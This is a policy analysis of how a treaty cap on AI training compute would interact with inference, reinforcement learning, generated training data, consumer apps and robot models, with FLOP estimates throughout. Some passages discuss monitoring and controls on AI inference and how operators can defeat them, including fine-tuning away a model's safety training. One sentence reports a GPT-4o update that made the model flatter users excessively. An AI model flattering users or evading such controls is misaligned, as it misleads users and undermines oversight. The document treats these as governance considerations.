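In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson gave early estimates of how much inference can substitute for training. Writing in 2023, before reasoning models existed, they found that the amount depended heavily on the task. Inference could replace the most training when a computer could check answers with little computation and failed attempts did no harm. They had seen these conditions only in programming and formal mathematics, and did not expect many economically important tasks to meet them. That expectation now looks too cautious, since writing software has become one of the main uses of AI.

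More recently, during a MIRI fellowship, Ruiloba Portilla grouped published test results by the models' training compute. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while the best trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla's post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25, but its token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

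| Date of estimate | Type of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Most language tasks | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 2023 | Step-by-step reasoning | 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 2023 | Answers a computer can check cheaply | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| 2026 | Graduate-level science questions | 10 times | 14 times, in tokens |
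| 2026 | Reasoning over long documents | About 10 times | About 10 times, in tokens |

The 2026 figures count tokens, and a token costs less on a smaller model. To convert the GPQA result into FLOP, suppose that both developers used 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The 10^24 model would then have about 91 billion parameters and the 10^25 model about 289 billion. By the inference rule, reaching 70% would take:

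- larger model: 2 × 289 billion × 111,300 = 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP
- smaller model: 2 × 91 billion × 1.6 million = 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The smaller model needs about 4.5 times as much inference computation to produce the same result, or 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP more. But training it took 9 × 10^24 FLOP less, so its developer could produce that result about 40 million times before the extra inference used up the saving. For a laboratory with a few very hard problems, the extra inference is tiny compared with the training saved, but a chatbot company answering hundreds of millions of such questions a day would use up the saving within hours.

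These numbers are rough because many of the training figures are estimates. The groups also mix models released at different times, so newer methods may explain part of what looks like inference replacing training. The analysis leaves out repeated attempts, one of the main ways to use more inference.

In the 2026 data too, scores stopped improving much beyond a certain number of tokens in every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined. In most half-years, the model that used the most tokens did not score highest. Models with more training did better at every token budget. This weakens a warning from Ord, who suggested that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. The ratio is arithmetically plausible, since three tenfold steps at the GPQA rate would take about 3,000 times as many tokens, but a model may stop improving long before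 then. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise finds that extra inference can substitute for training only within a limited span, often a few factors of ten.

Ord also expects plateaus but notes that companies keep pushing them back. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation on a task as the company's smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla also finds that newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores level off.

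On harder tasks, inference seems to be a weaker substitute for training. OpenAI released two open models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and training the larger one took nine times as much computation. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one, although the smaller model gained more on an easier test of agents. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which extra attempts beat extra training when the grader is good and the task is easy, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. This helps the case for a training cap, because its supporters worry most about models' ability to do difficult tasks.

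A developer working under a cap would plan for heavy inference from the start. With 10^24 FLOP, it could train a 91-billion-parameter model on 1.8 trillion tokens or an 8-billion-parameter model on about 20 trillion. The small model would probably be weaker on a single attempt, but it could make eleven attempts with the compute the large model uses for one. Roberts and colleagues found that once they included the compute used for repeated attempts, the best choice shifted strongly towards small models trained on much more text. They tested this on more than a hundred models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, using fairly simple tasks, so the result may not hold at the scale of the treaty limits.

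The capacity for running AI agents is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Negotiators who wanted to hold AI at the level a 10^24 model reaches in ordinary use would therefore need to set the cap below 10^24. Based on the GPQA figures, it might have to be a tenth of that, which is the MIRI draft's limit for post-training.

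### When inference is part of training

Some inference takes place inside a training run. In reinforcement learning, only the updates that follow the practice attempts and grading change the model's parameters. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives an unusually clear breakdown of the cost of this process for a large model. The attempts took 43.8%, grading 12.7% and the parameter updates 43.5%. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a software-engineering test from 58.4 to 72.6.

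Suppose Xiaomi wanted to repeat this on the same model after the MIRI draft took effect. The model uses 42 billion parameters per token, and each round of updates used about 3 billion tokens. By the training rule, each round would take 7.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Xiaomi would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP after about 130 rounds. If inspectors also counted the computation used to generate the attempts, each round would take about 10^21 FLOP, and the limit would allow about 100 rounds. Counting grading and discarded attempts would reduce the number further.

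The counting rule matters more when attempts take a larger share of the computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reinforcement-learning run, spread over many separate computers, in which inference took about four times as much computation as the training updates, and predicts that inference's share will grow. A treaty that counted only the updates would let that developer use about five times as much computation as the limit.

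The MIRI draft defines a training run broadly enough to include repeated self-play as well as reinforcement learning, so the natural reading is that the attempts count. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on the reinforcement learning for this model. At around $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the run was probably well above the 10^23 FLOP limit, whether or not the attempts are included.

The draft is less clear about data that one model generates to train another later. It lists data generation among the methods for creating frontier models, but does not specify whether the computation used for this counts towards a threshold. Aguirre's proposal would count it. The European Union's guidelines for its AI Act also count it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

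Even with a rule, the total computation can be hard to calculate. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 61,000 hours of H100 time for its experiments and another 3,500 for generating tasks and practice environments. The researchers also spent about $2,800 on access to other companies' closed models. Converting that spending into FLOP would require knowing the size of those models, and the companies that ran them were only serving a customer. Developers also discard much of the data they generate and may use the rest in several models. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count all the computation used to generate data, or only the computation behind the data that went into a particular model.

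The greater concern is that a developer could repeat the process. Ord describes a cycle in which a company uses extra inference to get better answers from a model, trains a new model to give answers of that quality directly, and then starts again with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way in 2017. It played against itself, searching through possible moves with thousands of calls to its neural network, and trained the network on the results, so the network learned much of what the search had discovered. After 40 days, the program was rated 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

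It is unclear whether general language models can improve as much this way as Go programs have. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so every game is easy to grade. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet visibly succeeded with language models, although OpenAI had reportedly used o1 to produce training data for o3. Ruiloba Portilla considers using models to generate training data a more serious challenge to training caps than using them to give users long answers, because good training examples are becoming much cheaper to generate. The cost of reaching a given score on one standard set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year, though estimates vary widely.

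The MIRI draft would partly guard against this by counting the training step in each cycle towards the post-training limit and, above 10^22 FLOP, requiring the developer to show inspectors all its training data. The inspectors might then notice that another model had written it. But the limit restricts the amount of material a model can learn from, not its quality, and the draft has no rule for adding successive runs together. A cap would be much harder to get around if it counted practice attempts and generated data, and added up the cycles.

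### Whether existing models are still safe to exempt

The MIRI draft's exemption for inference is based on a judgement about the models that existed in August 2025. Scher and colleagues say governments would need to control inference if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or if it could substantially automate AI development, because it might then find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. They also warn that if models kept improving before an agreement took effect, monitoring inference would get harder and might become impossible.

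Ruiloba Portilla finds that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, so an exemption for every existing model covers more ability now than it did in August 2025. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 on cybersecurity tasks as well as programming, and its scores rose in both. The company presents such training as a path towards models that improve themselves. Test scores alone do not show that a model could run a research programme or carry out a serious attack, but the exemption rests on the assumption that these abilities are weak.

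*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, still assumes that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. But it counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that would, or do either after modification. Barnett writes that AI companies are racing to automate their own research, and that the danger from this may be less apparent than that from a model that can do harm directly. Nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model has become dangerous in this way.

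Automated research could quickly weaken a fixed cap. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the upper end, a year's progress would let a developer working within 10^24 FLOP match a model that takes 6 × 10^25 today. A treaty would leave researchers, human or artificial, with less computation for experiments, which should slow that progress.

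If a model could do serious harm with only a little inference, governments could not prevent that harm by limiting total inference, because a limit low enough to work would shut down nearly every useful service.

A treaty signed now should therefore not exempt every existing model automatically. The case for exempting models that existed in August 2025 is still fairly good, although better agent software may have made some of them more capable. A model's release date is only a rough guide to what it can do, so governments would need to test each one with plenty of inference and good tools.

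### Stopping earlier, monitoring use or approving models

Barnett argues that governments should act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. Training leaves copies on many machines, and no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore considers creating such a model almost irreversible. He recommends stopping early because nobody can identify in advance the level at which models become dangerous.

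This is a strong argument about reversibility, but it doesn't help governments decide when to stop. Someone could have made it about any earlier generation of models, and acting on it would have meant giving up useful products each time. It may also come too late for the strongest current models. A cap could prevent more capable successors, but governments would have to deal with the existing models in some other way.

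Treaty members could allow existing models to run while inspectors look for forbidden uses. Scher and Thiergart point out that this works only if inspectors know about all the inference and can monitor it. They suggest keeping a model's parameters inside a secure, closely monitored data centre, which could work for a closed model but not for one that people have already downloaded. Deciding what to forbid is also difficult. A company checking its own network for weaknesses asks for much the same help as an attacker, and research into making AI safer can resemble research into making it more capable.

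Scher and Thiergart also consider designing models to refuse work that would break an international agreement. They thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for 2024 models, but that it might be extremely hard for more advanced ones.

The third possibility is to let chips run only models on an approved list. Inspectors would need to check only which model was running, not judge each conversation, so users would keep more privacy. The approval tests would have to account for long reasoning, repeated attempts and good agent software, or a model could pass and then prove much more capable in use. Ord makes a similar recommendation for risk assessments in general, and notes that the European Union's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to account for inference.

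Small computers are a problem for both monitoring and approval. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, by Barnett's figures, and 16 H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a cluster just small enough to escape declaration under the MIRI draft could hold one. To contain a dangerous model, governments would have to bring much smaller clusters into monitored buildings, which would affect many more businesses and universities. Barnett notes that dangerous uses might need so much inference that only large, monitored sites could support them, but inference is getting cheaper so quickly that this may not stay true.

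In September 2026, Ansari reviewed twenty controls on inference, covering ways to monitor use, verify what is running and enforce limits. Fifteen received the top rating, "currently deployable", which means only that at least one major commercial provider already uses the underlying technology. It does not mean that a regulator could depend on the control. The ratings also involve judgement. A second person checked seven of the twenty, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two.

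Ansari then considered who might try to defeat the controls, from ordinary users to the organisations that operate the models. The controls work best when the operator cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. Someone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in restrictions, although controls on the surrounding platform may still work. None of the twenty controls is adequate against a highly capable operator backed by a state.

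The twenty existing tools are a useful start for a national regulator dealing with companies that mostly want to comply. A treaty between the United States and China has to work when the operator is the other government, and all twenty tools fall short in that case. The two governments would also need physical inspections, and might still have to switch off some chips that run the strongest models.

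The effects on industry would be uneven. A customer-service bot or a translation app can run on a model far weaker than the best, so an approved list need not affect it. Companies that sell agents for software engineering or security testing rely on the abilities that governments would most want to restrict. These companies would be the most likely to lose access to their best models or have inspectors monitoring their customers' work, even if the treaty's main limits applied only to training.

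## Consumer apps: which changes need new training

An assistant app consists of one or more trained models and the ordinary software around them. A training-compute cap applies only to changes in the models' parameters, so a company could still change the software as often as it liked. The cap's effect on the app's quality would depend on how much of that quality comes from the software and how often the models need further training.

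### The layers of an assistant app

When a user asks whether tomorrow's train is running, the app first assembles a long text for the model. It starts with the company's instructions on tone and forbidden subjects, followed by the recent conversation and any notes the app has saved about the user. If the model's output calls for a web search or a timetable query, the app runs it and adds the result to the text. Filters check the question and the answer for dangerous content, and the interface displays the answer or reads it aloud.

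Engineers call the software that manages all this a harness or scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared harnesses using public leaderboard results. Their definition also includes written guides to particular tasks and the rules for when one model calls another.

The table shows what the MIRI draft, the strictest of the current proposals, would require for common changes. The FLOP figures come from the training rule.

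| Change to the app | Training FLOP | What the MIRI draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions or interface | None | Nothing |
| Newer documents or a better search engine | None | Nothing |
| Saved notes about the user | None | Nothing |
| Connection to a calendar or shop | None, unless the model needs practice with it | Nothing |
| New tone or specialism (8 billion parameters, 10 million tokens) | 4.8 × 10^17 | Nothing |
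| New safety filter (1 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens) | 6 × 10^18 | Nothing |
| Newer knowledge (32 billion active parameters, 6 billion tokens) | 1.2 × 10^21 | Nothing |
| The same model, 100 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10^22 | Approval and inspection |
| The same model, 600 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 | Banned |
| New general model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Banned |

Apps usually add memory without training the model, by storing notes and pasting them back into the text it reads. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an experimental version that keeps notes during a long job and can search the parts of its work that no longer fit in the model's input.

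A company could instead fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each user's conversations, which would be training. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a million tokens per user, each copy would take 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP, a trivial amount, but copies for about 210,000 users would together take 10^22 FLOP. Because the MIRI draft has no rule for adding runs together, the company could not tell whether it needed approval.

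### Three typical updates

**Instructions and search.** Changing an app's instructions, or the documents it can look up, uses no training FLOP. If an airline's assistant gives customers last year's baggage rules, the airline can fix this by replacing the document.

How much search helps depends on the model. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two open models answered French trivia questions with and without a search tool. Search raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the older Llama 3.1 8B's only from 51% to 63%. Qwen may have gained more because its developers had trained it to use tools. *WildSEEK* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models and found that search did not meaningfully improve factual accuracy overall. Only Gemini 3.1 showed a statistically significant improvement, and it was small.

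*Look It Up* (2025) found that search seldom introduced new errors, but that many answers stayed wrong even after the model searched. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), search helped models find and correct false statements, generally more than extra reasoning did, but the benefit depended on the quality of the results and the model's ability to use them. Search can therefore keep an app's facts current, but it won't make a weak model good at judging sources.

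**Fine-tuning.** Suppose a company wants an 8-billion-parameter model to answer customers in its own style. It might use 10 million tokens, or 20,000 conversations of 500 tokens each:

- 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP

That is about 1/20,000 of the Monitored Threshold. A single H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed would finish in about 20 minutes. The company could repeat the run every day for 57 years before the total reached 10^22 FLOP, so even a strict rule for adding runs together would hardly affect it.

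**Newer knowledge.** A model's built-in knowledge stops at the date of its training data. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Each billion tokens of new text would take about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so its owner would have these limits:

- up to 52 billion tokens without approval
- up to about 520 billion tokens with approval

The higher limit allows only about 3% as much text as K2's original training used, but that may well be enough. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*) further trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web text from after their original training data ended. Six billion carefully chosen tokens worked nearly as well as 40 billion chosen less strictly. In the two models they checked, performance levelled off within the first third of this further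 training. Training a model of K2's size on even 40 billion tokens would take only 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which needs no approval.

OLMo 2 7B, an open research model, scored 0.09 higher on questions about later news, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama 3.2 1B became slightly worse. Across all the runs, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each new one they gained, although average scores on thirteen general tests barely changed. A company would need to check that a refresh had not damaged answers its users relied on.

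The order of the training stages could cause more trouble than the amount of text. Öncel and colleagues recommend adding new knowledge before teaching a model to follow instructions. To do that with an existing product, a company would have to return to the pre-trained version and repeat the later stages, all of which the MIRI draft counts as post-training. One such stage, Xiaomi's reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6, probably exceeded the 10^23 limit by itself.

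*Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes a possible way round this. A short stage of extra training raised a model's accuracy on current facts from 42% to 98%, with no loss of general ability. The model had 9 billion parameters and could already follow instructions. But the training material was dated records about individual people, which are much tidier than news, so search looks like the safer way for most apps to keep up with events.

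### How much better software helps

If a company could not train a stronger model, its engineers would presumably put more effort into the harness. Recent experiments that keep the model fixed show different benefits from this work, largely because they use different baselines.

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models improve their own harnesses, starting from a short prompt and basic tools for handling files and running commands. Each model reviewed its failures and proposed small changes. The system kept a change only if it raised the score on one of two sets of tasks without lowering it on the other. Success rates rose by 3.5 to 40.6 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and test. GLM-5, a Chinese model, made the largest gain, from 44.4% to 85% on AppWorld, which tests errands across several apps and so resembles a consumer assistant's work.

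Many of the changes were simple, such as telling a model to stop and reconsider after 50 tool messages. Because both sets of tasks were used to decide which changes to keep, the final scores may be somewhat too high.

Other experiments also found large effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three harnesses on questions that require research and tools, and the choice of harness changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 points. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a coding agent with very little room for text. The agent solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43, when the harness shortened old tool results as the space filled up and stepped in when the agent got stuck. This is encouraging for phones, which have little memory.

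Automatic search can sometimes improve a good harness too. The system in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) beat the best earlier design for a text-sorting task by 7.7 points while giving the model a quarter as much text to read.

Comparisons of finished products usually show smaller differences. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated the runs unchanged. Where they had enough data to bound the difference between two harnesses, it was 2 to 5 points. Switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. Particular pairs were exceptions, and one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model but led by 14 with another. Epoch AI found differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on a standard programming test.

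METR (2026) compared how long a task AI agents could complete using its own general-purpose harnesses and using Claude Code and Codex, the specialised products from Anthropic and OpenAI. It found no significant difference for the two models it tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. However, METR's agents worked without human help, while the commercial products are mostly for people who check in as the work proceeds.

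The closest parallel to an app under a training cap is a study by Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. It tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, with the same model on 50 programming tasks. The later releases showed no statistically significant improvement and used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks could miss a small improvement, and the test did not measure convenience, so users may still have preferred the newer versions. But the result suggests that years of steady work on the software might not make a fixed model solve harder problems.

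Software can make a much larger difference to cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but the tokens needed per solved task differed by a factor of 40. Gundlach and colleagues found cases where changing the harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

Gundlach and colleagues also concluded that, after allowing for price, the harness explained more of the variation in results than the model did. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), however, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst harnesses. Most of the comparisons by Gundlach and colleagues were between a harness built for one test and a general-purpose one, and a specialised harness may not work as well elsewhere. A consumer app has to handle whatever its users ask, so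 the Harbor result is probably the better guide.

An app with crude software could therefore improve a lot under a cap. A mature app would have less to gain in ability, though it might still become much cheaper to run.

### Voice, images and video

Many assistants use separate models to speak, draw or make video. The MIRI draft applies the same FLOP limits to these models, because its definition of AI covers nearly any system that learns or performs cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad, and they don't want it to cover obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition.

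Few companies publish how much computation they used to train their generators, but the developers of some open models have reported how long they ran their chips. The estimates below assume that the chips ran at a third of their theoretical maximum speed.

| Model | Output | Reported chip time | Approximate FLOP | Training from scratch under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokoro-82M (2025) | Speech | 1,000 hours on A100s | 4 × 10^20 | Allowed |
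| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | Images | 150,000 hours on A100s | 6 × 10^22 | Allowed with approval |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (2025) | Video | 100,000 hours on H200s | 1.2 × 10^23 | Allowed with approval |

The leading commercial video services may have used far more, but the table suggests that small companies could still build new generators, particularly for speech.

The "from scratch" condition would cause a problem for models built like Open-Sora 2.0, whose developers saved computation by starting from Flux, an existing image generator. If a developer did the same after the agreement took effect, the draft would treat the work as post-training of an old model and ban it for exceeding 10^23 FLOP. Without an exemption, the developer could only seek approval to train a similar video model from scratch, at greater expense. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit to prevent large upgrades to powerful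 existing models, and a video generator seems to have little to do with that concern.

### Phones and downloadable models

Some phone apps send every request to a data centre, while others run a small model on the phone. Phone chips are far too slow for the treaty's cluster rules to apply. Training a small model takes well below even the lowest cap. Google's Gemma 3 1B took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train and Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10^23, based on the token counts that Öncel and colleagues give. A company could train either from scratch with approval, and a run slightly smaller than Gemma's would not need approval.

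But companies often make a phone model by shrinking a larger one. Meta produced Llama 3.2 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B and training the remainder to imitate larger models. This training used up to 9 trillion tokens and as much as 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Doing the same to a pre-agreement model after the treaty took effect would break the post-training limit, even though the result would be smaller and probably weaker than the original. Negotiators could fix this by exempting models that tests show are no more capable than the ones they came from.

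Open-weight models would give app developers some security. If the company that trained a model closed or stopped supporting it, developers could keep running their own copies and adapt them within the same limits. But nobody can force a fix onto copies that people have already downloaded. A FLOP limit also wouldn't stop people from fine-tuning away a model's safety training, which can take even less computation than the customer-service example.

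### What users would lose

The most obvious loss would be the next generation of models. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, users would keep today's leading models, plus any improvements software could bring. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would hold back only the largest successors.

Users would also wait longer for fixes to faults that need new training. Many faults can be fixed quickly without it. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o had made the model flatter users excessively. Within days, the company changed the model's instructions and then restored the previous version. A cap would allow both steps. But restoring an old version works only if that version lacks the fault, and new instructions may only hide a habit that the model learned through long reinforcement learning.

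Most safety updates that train a model on written examples would use too little compute to need approval. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, training on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the Monitored Threshold. Reinforcement learning uses much more. If each round took as much compute as in Xiaomi's run, including the practice attempts, a safety update would need approval after about ten rounds and become illegal after about a hundred.

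Approval could be slow because the American and Chinese inspectors must both agree and the MIRI draft gives them no deadline. A repair based on new safety research might also have to wait for officials to add its technique to the approved list.

A closely related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats 30 days without a reply as approval, but lets the inspectors extend that period as often as they like, subject to appeal. A month is a long time to leave a serious fault in an app that hundreds of millions of people use. The company could add a filter or switch off the affected feature in the meantime, though this would make the app less useful to people with a legitimate need for that feature.

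Both drafts list safety evaluations among the activities officials may exempt, but neither lists safety training. Negotiators could add it and have inspectors approve urgent repairs by default. But training a model to be more reliable often makes it more capable too, so a developer could present an upgrade as a repair. Inspectors could test the model before and after training, but thorough tests would bring back some of the delay.

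### Harms that a cap would leave to other laws

A training cap would not address the harm that existing apps cause. A chatbot can give a teenager dangerous advice, expose a private conversation or pressure someone into a purchase without further training. Consumer, child-protection and privacy law would still govern these harms.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Operators can meet most of these duties by changing instructions, filters and the interface, so a ban on large training runs would not justify delaying them.

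## Robots: how they are trained and how much fits under a cap

A training cap would not affect most robots at work today, because engineers program their movements step by step. It could affect newer robots that learn from examples and follow spoken instructions. Where developers have disclosed enough to estimate the computation, each training run took between about 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP seems to leave plenty of room. But most of these developers start from an existing model, and the MIRI draft limits that kind of training to 10^23 FLOP.

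### From programmed arms to robot foundation models

A conventional industrial robot repeats a fixed sequence of movements. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) gives the example of a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The large majority of industrial robots in use follow such a script or a human operator's commands. Amazon has more than a million robotic units, most of them with limited autonomy. Some of these machines use a trained vision system to find objects, but that normally takes far less computation than any of the proposed treaties would restrict.

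Robots need more flexibility when the objects and rooms around them keep changing. The usual solution is a vision-language-action model, the most common kind of robot foundation model. It takes in camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, reviewed 89 works and found that most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with a leading chatbot.

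Developers usually begin with a vision-language model that has learned from the web to connect pictures with words. It can recognise a mug and work out what "put it by the sink" means, but it cannot move a robot arm. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence, a Californian start-up, built a general-purpose robot model on the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The company added an "action expert" of 860 million parameters to produce the movements.

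The model then needs demonstrations. People steer a robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of such recordings for π0, its 2024 model, which is roughly five years of full-time work for one person. Developers increasingly add video from cameras that people wear while doing ordinary jobs. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of it. Software estimated the positions of the wearers' wrists and fingers so that the model could learn to predict hand movements.

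In *τ0-VLA* (2026), for example, training starts from a 2-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen series. The developers first train a new part that produces the robot's actions, without letting this change the original model, because early errors could disrupt what that model has already learned. They then train both parts together. Finally, they fine-tune the result for each task on a small set of demonstrations, using the robot, cameras and objects it will work with.

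Simulation lets a robot practise without breaking anything. Nvidia's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, learned partly from 780,000 simulated attempts. Robots can also improve from their own real-world experience. Kadam and Parsa describe a Physical Intelligence method that scores each action by how much better than expected it turned out. The company applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest task, the robot did more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often.

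Once trained, the model sends the robot a short series of movements and can calculate the next series while the robot carries out the first. π0 needs 73 milliseconds for each series on an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming PCs. Larger models need much more hardware. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter controller, initially took 5.7 seconds per series, too slow for the robot to react to its surroundings. Its developers reduced this to 0.15 seconds with newer data-centre chips and better software. None of this computation would count towards a training cap, though limits on chips could still affect it.

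### Converting chip time into FLOP

Robotics papers seldom give a FLOP total, but some report how many chips the developers used and for how long. The conversion is:

- training FLOP ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × chip speed in FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training program achieves. *OpenVLA* (2024), which describes an open-weight robot model, reports 64 Nvidia A100 chips running for 14 days, or 21,500 chip-hours. An A100 can do 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. With a utilisation of one third, as in the estimates for image and video generators:

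- 21,500 × 3,600 × 312 trillion × 1/3 = 8 × 10^21 FLOP

That is just below the Monitored Threshold. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) assumes a utilisation of 55.2%, which would put OpenVLA at 1.3 × 10^22, enough to require approval. Chip-hours alone therefore cannot settle borderline cases, and a developer close to a limit would have to count the operations in its program.

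The table applies the one-third assumption to several other runs. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes the first of Nvidia's humanoid models, while *InstructVLA* (2025), *LAP* (2026) and *AtomEgo* (2026) describe research models. *FineVLA* (2026) includes RoboFine-VLM, which writes detailed descriptions of what robots do in videos and does not control a robot.

EgoScale (Zheng et al.) reports 100,000 training steps of 8,192 examples each but no run time. The compute estimate assumes 3 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens per example, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

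| Model | Reported chip time | Approximate FLOP | Share of 10^22 | Share of 10^23 | Share of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *InstructVLA* | 2,500 hours on A100s | 9 × 10^20 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| *LAP* | 3,200 hours on Google TPU v6e chips | 3.5 × 10^21 | 35% | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| *AtomEgo* | 2,300 hours on B200s | 6 × 10^21 | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |
| *OpenVLA* | 21,500 hours on A100s | 8 × 10^21 | 80% | 8% | 0.8% |
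| RoboFine-VLM | 10,200 hours on H200s | 1.2 × 10^22 | 120% | 12% | 1.2% |
| EgoScale | Not stated | 1.5 × 10^22 | 150% | 15% | 1.5% |
| *GR00T N1* | 50,000 hours on H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 600% | 60% | 6% |
| π0.7 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini Robotics | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Physical Intelligence and Google do not appear to have published the chip-hours used to train any of the π models or Gemini Robotics. Kadam and Parsa could not find even a parameter count for Gemini Robotics. Nvidia has documented its later GR00T models only in release notes. N1.6 used more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and N1.7 added 20,000 hours of human video, so their training may well have taken more computation than N1's.

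The number of chips is a poor guide to the size of a training run. *Thousand-GPU Large-Scale Training and Optimization Recipe for AI-Native Cloud Embodied Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) reports training GR00T N1.5 on 1,024 chips. After the engineers fixed delays in loading the data, one pass through 100 million video frames took only about 22 minutes. Even if the chips were H100s, that is about 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

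All these runs are tiny compared with those for language models. GR00T N1 took about one eight-thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Every robot model with a known total used at most one-sixteenth of 10^24 FLOP, so it would fit under a cap at that level and far under a cap of 10^27.

### Why the post-training limit comes first

π0.7 started from Gemma 3 and AtomEgo from a Google model called PaliGemma, so a repeat of either project would count as post-training under the MIRI draft and be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

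GR00T N1 would use about 60% of the 10^23 FLOP limit, or 98% if the chips reached a utilisation of 55.2%. A version with twice as much training would be illegal in either case. Nvidia's 1,024-chip cluster would reach the limit in three and a half days. At the rental price of around $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, that run would cost about $100,000, less than the $130,000 that Rivière and Denain give as the price of one humanoid from the American company Figure. The limit would therefore affect robotics companies that are small by the standards of the AI industry.

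A company could try to get more room under the cap by training a new vision-language model. Robotics companies have an advantage here because their base models are small. Google trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on about 4 trillion tokens, which took roughly 10^23 FLOP by the training rule. With the inspectors' approval, a robotics company could train a replacement using only about a tenth of the Strict Threshold.

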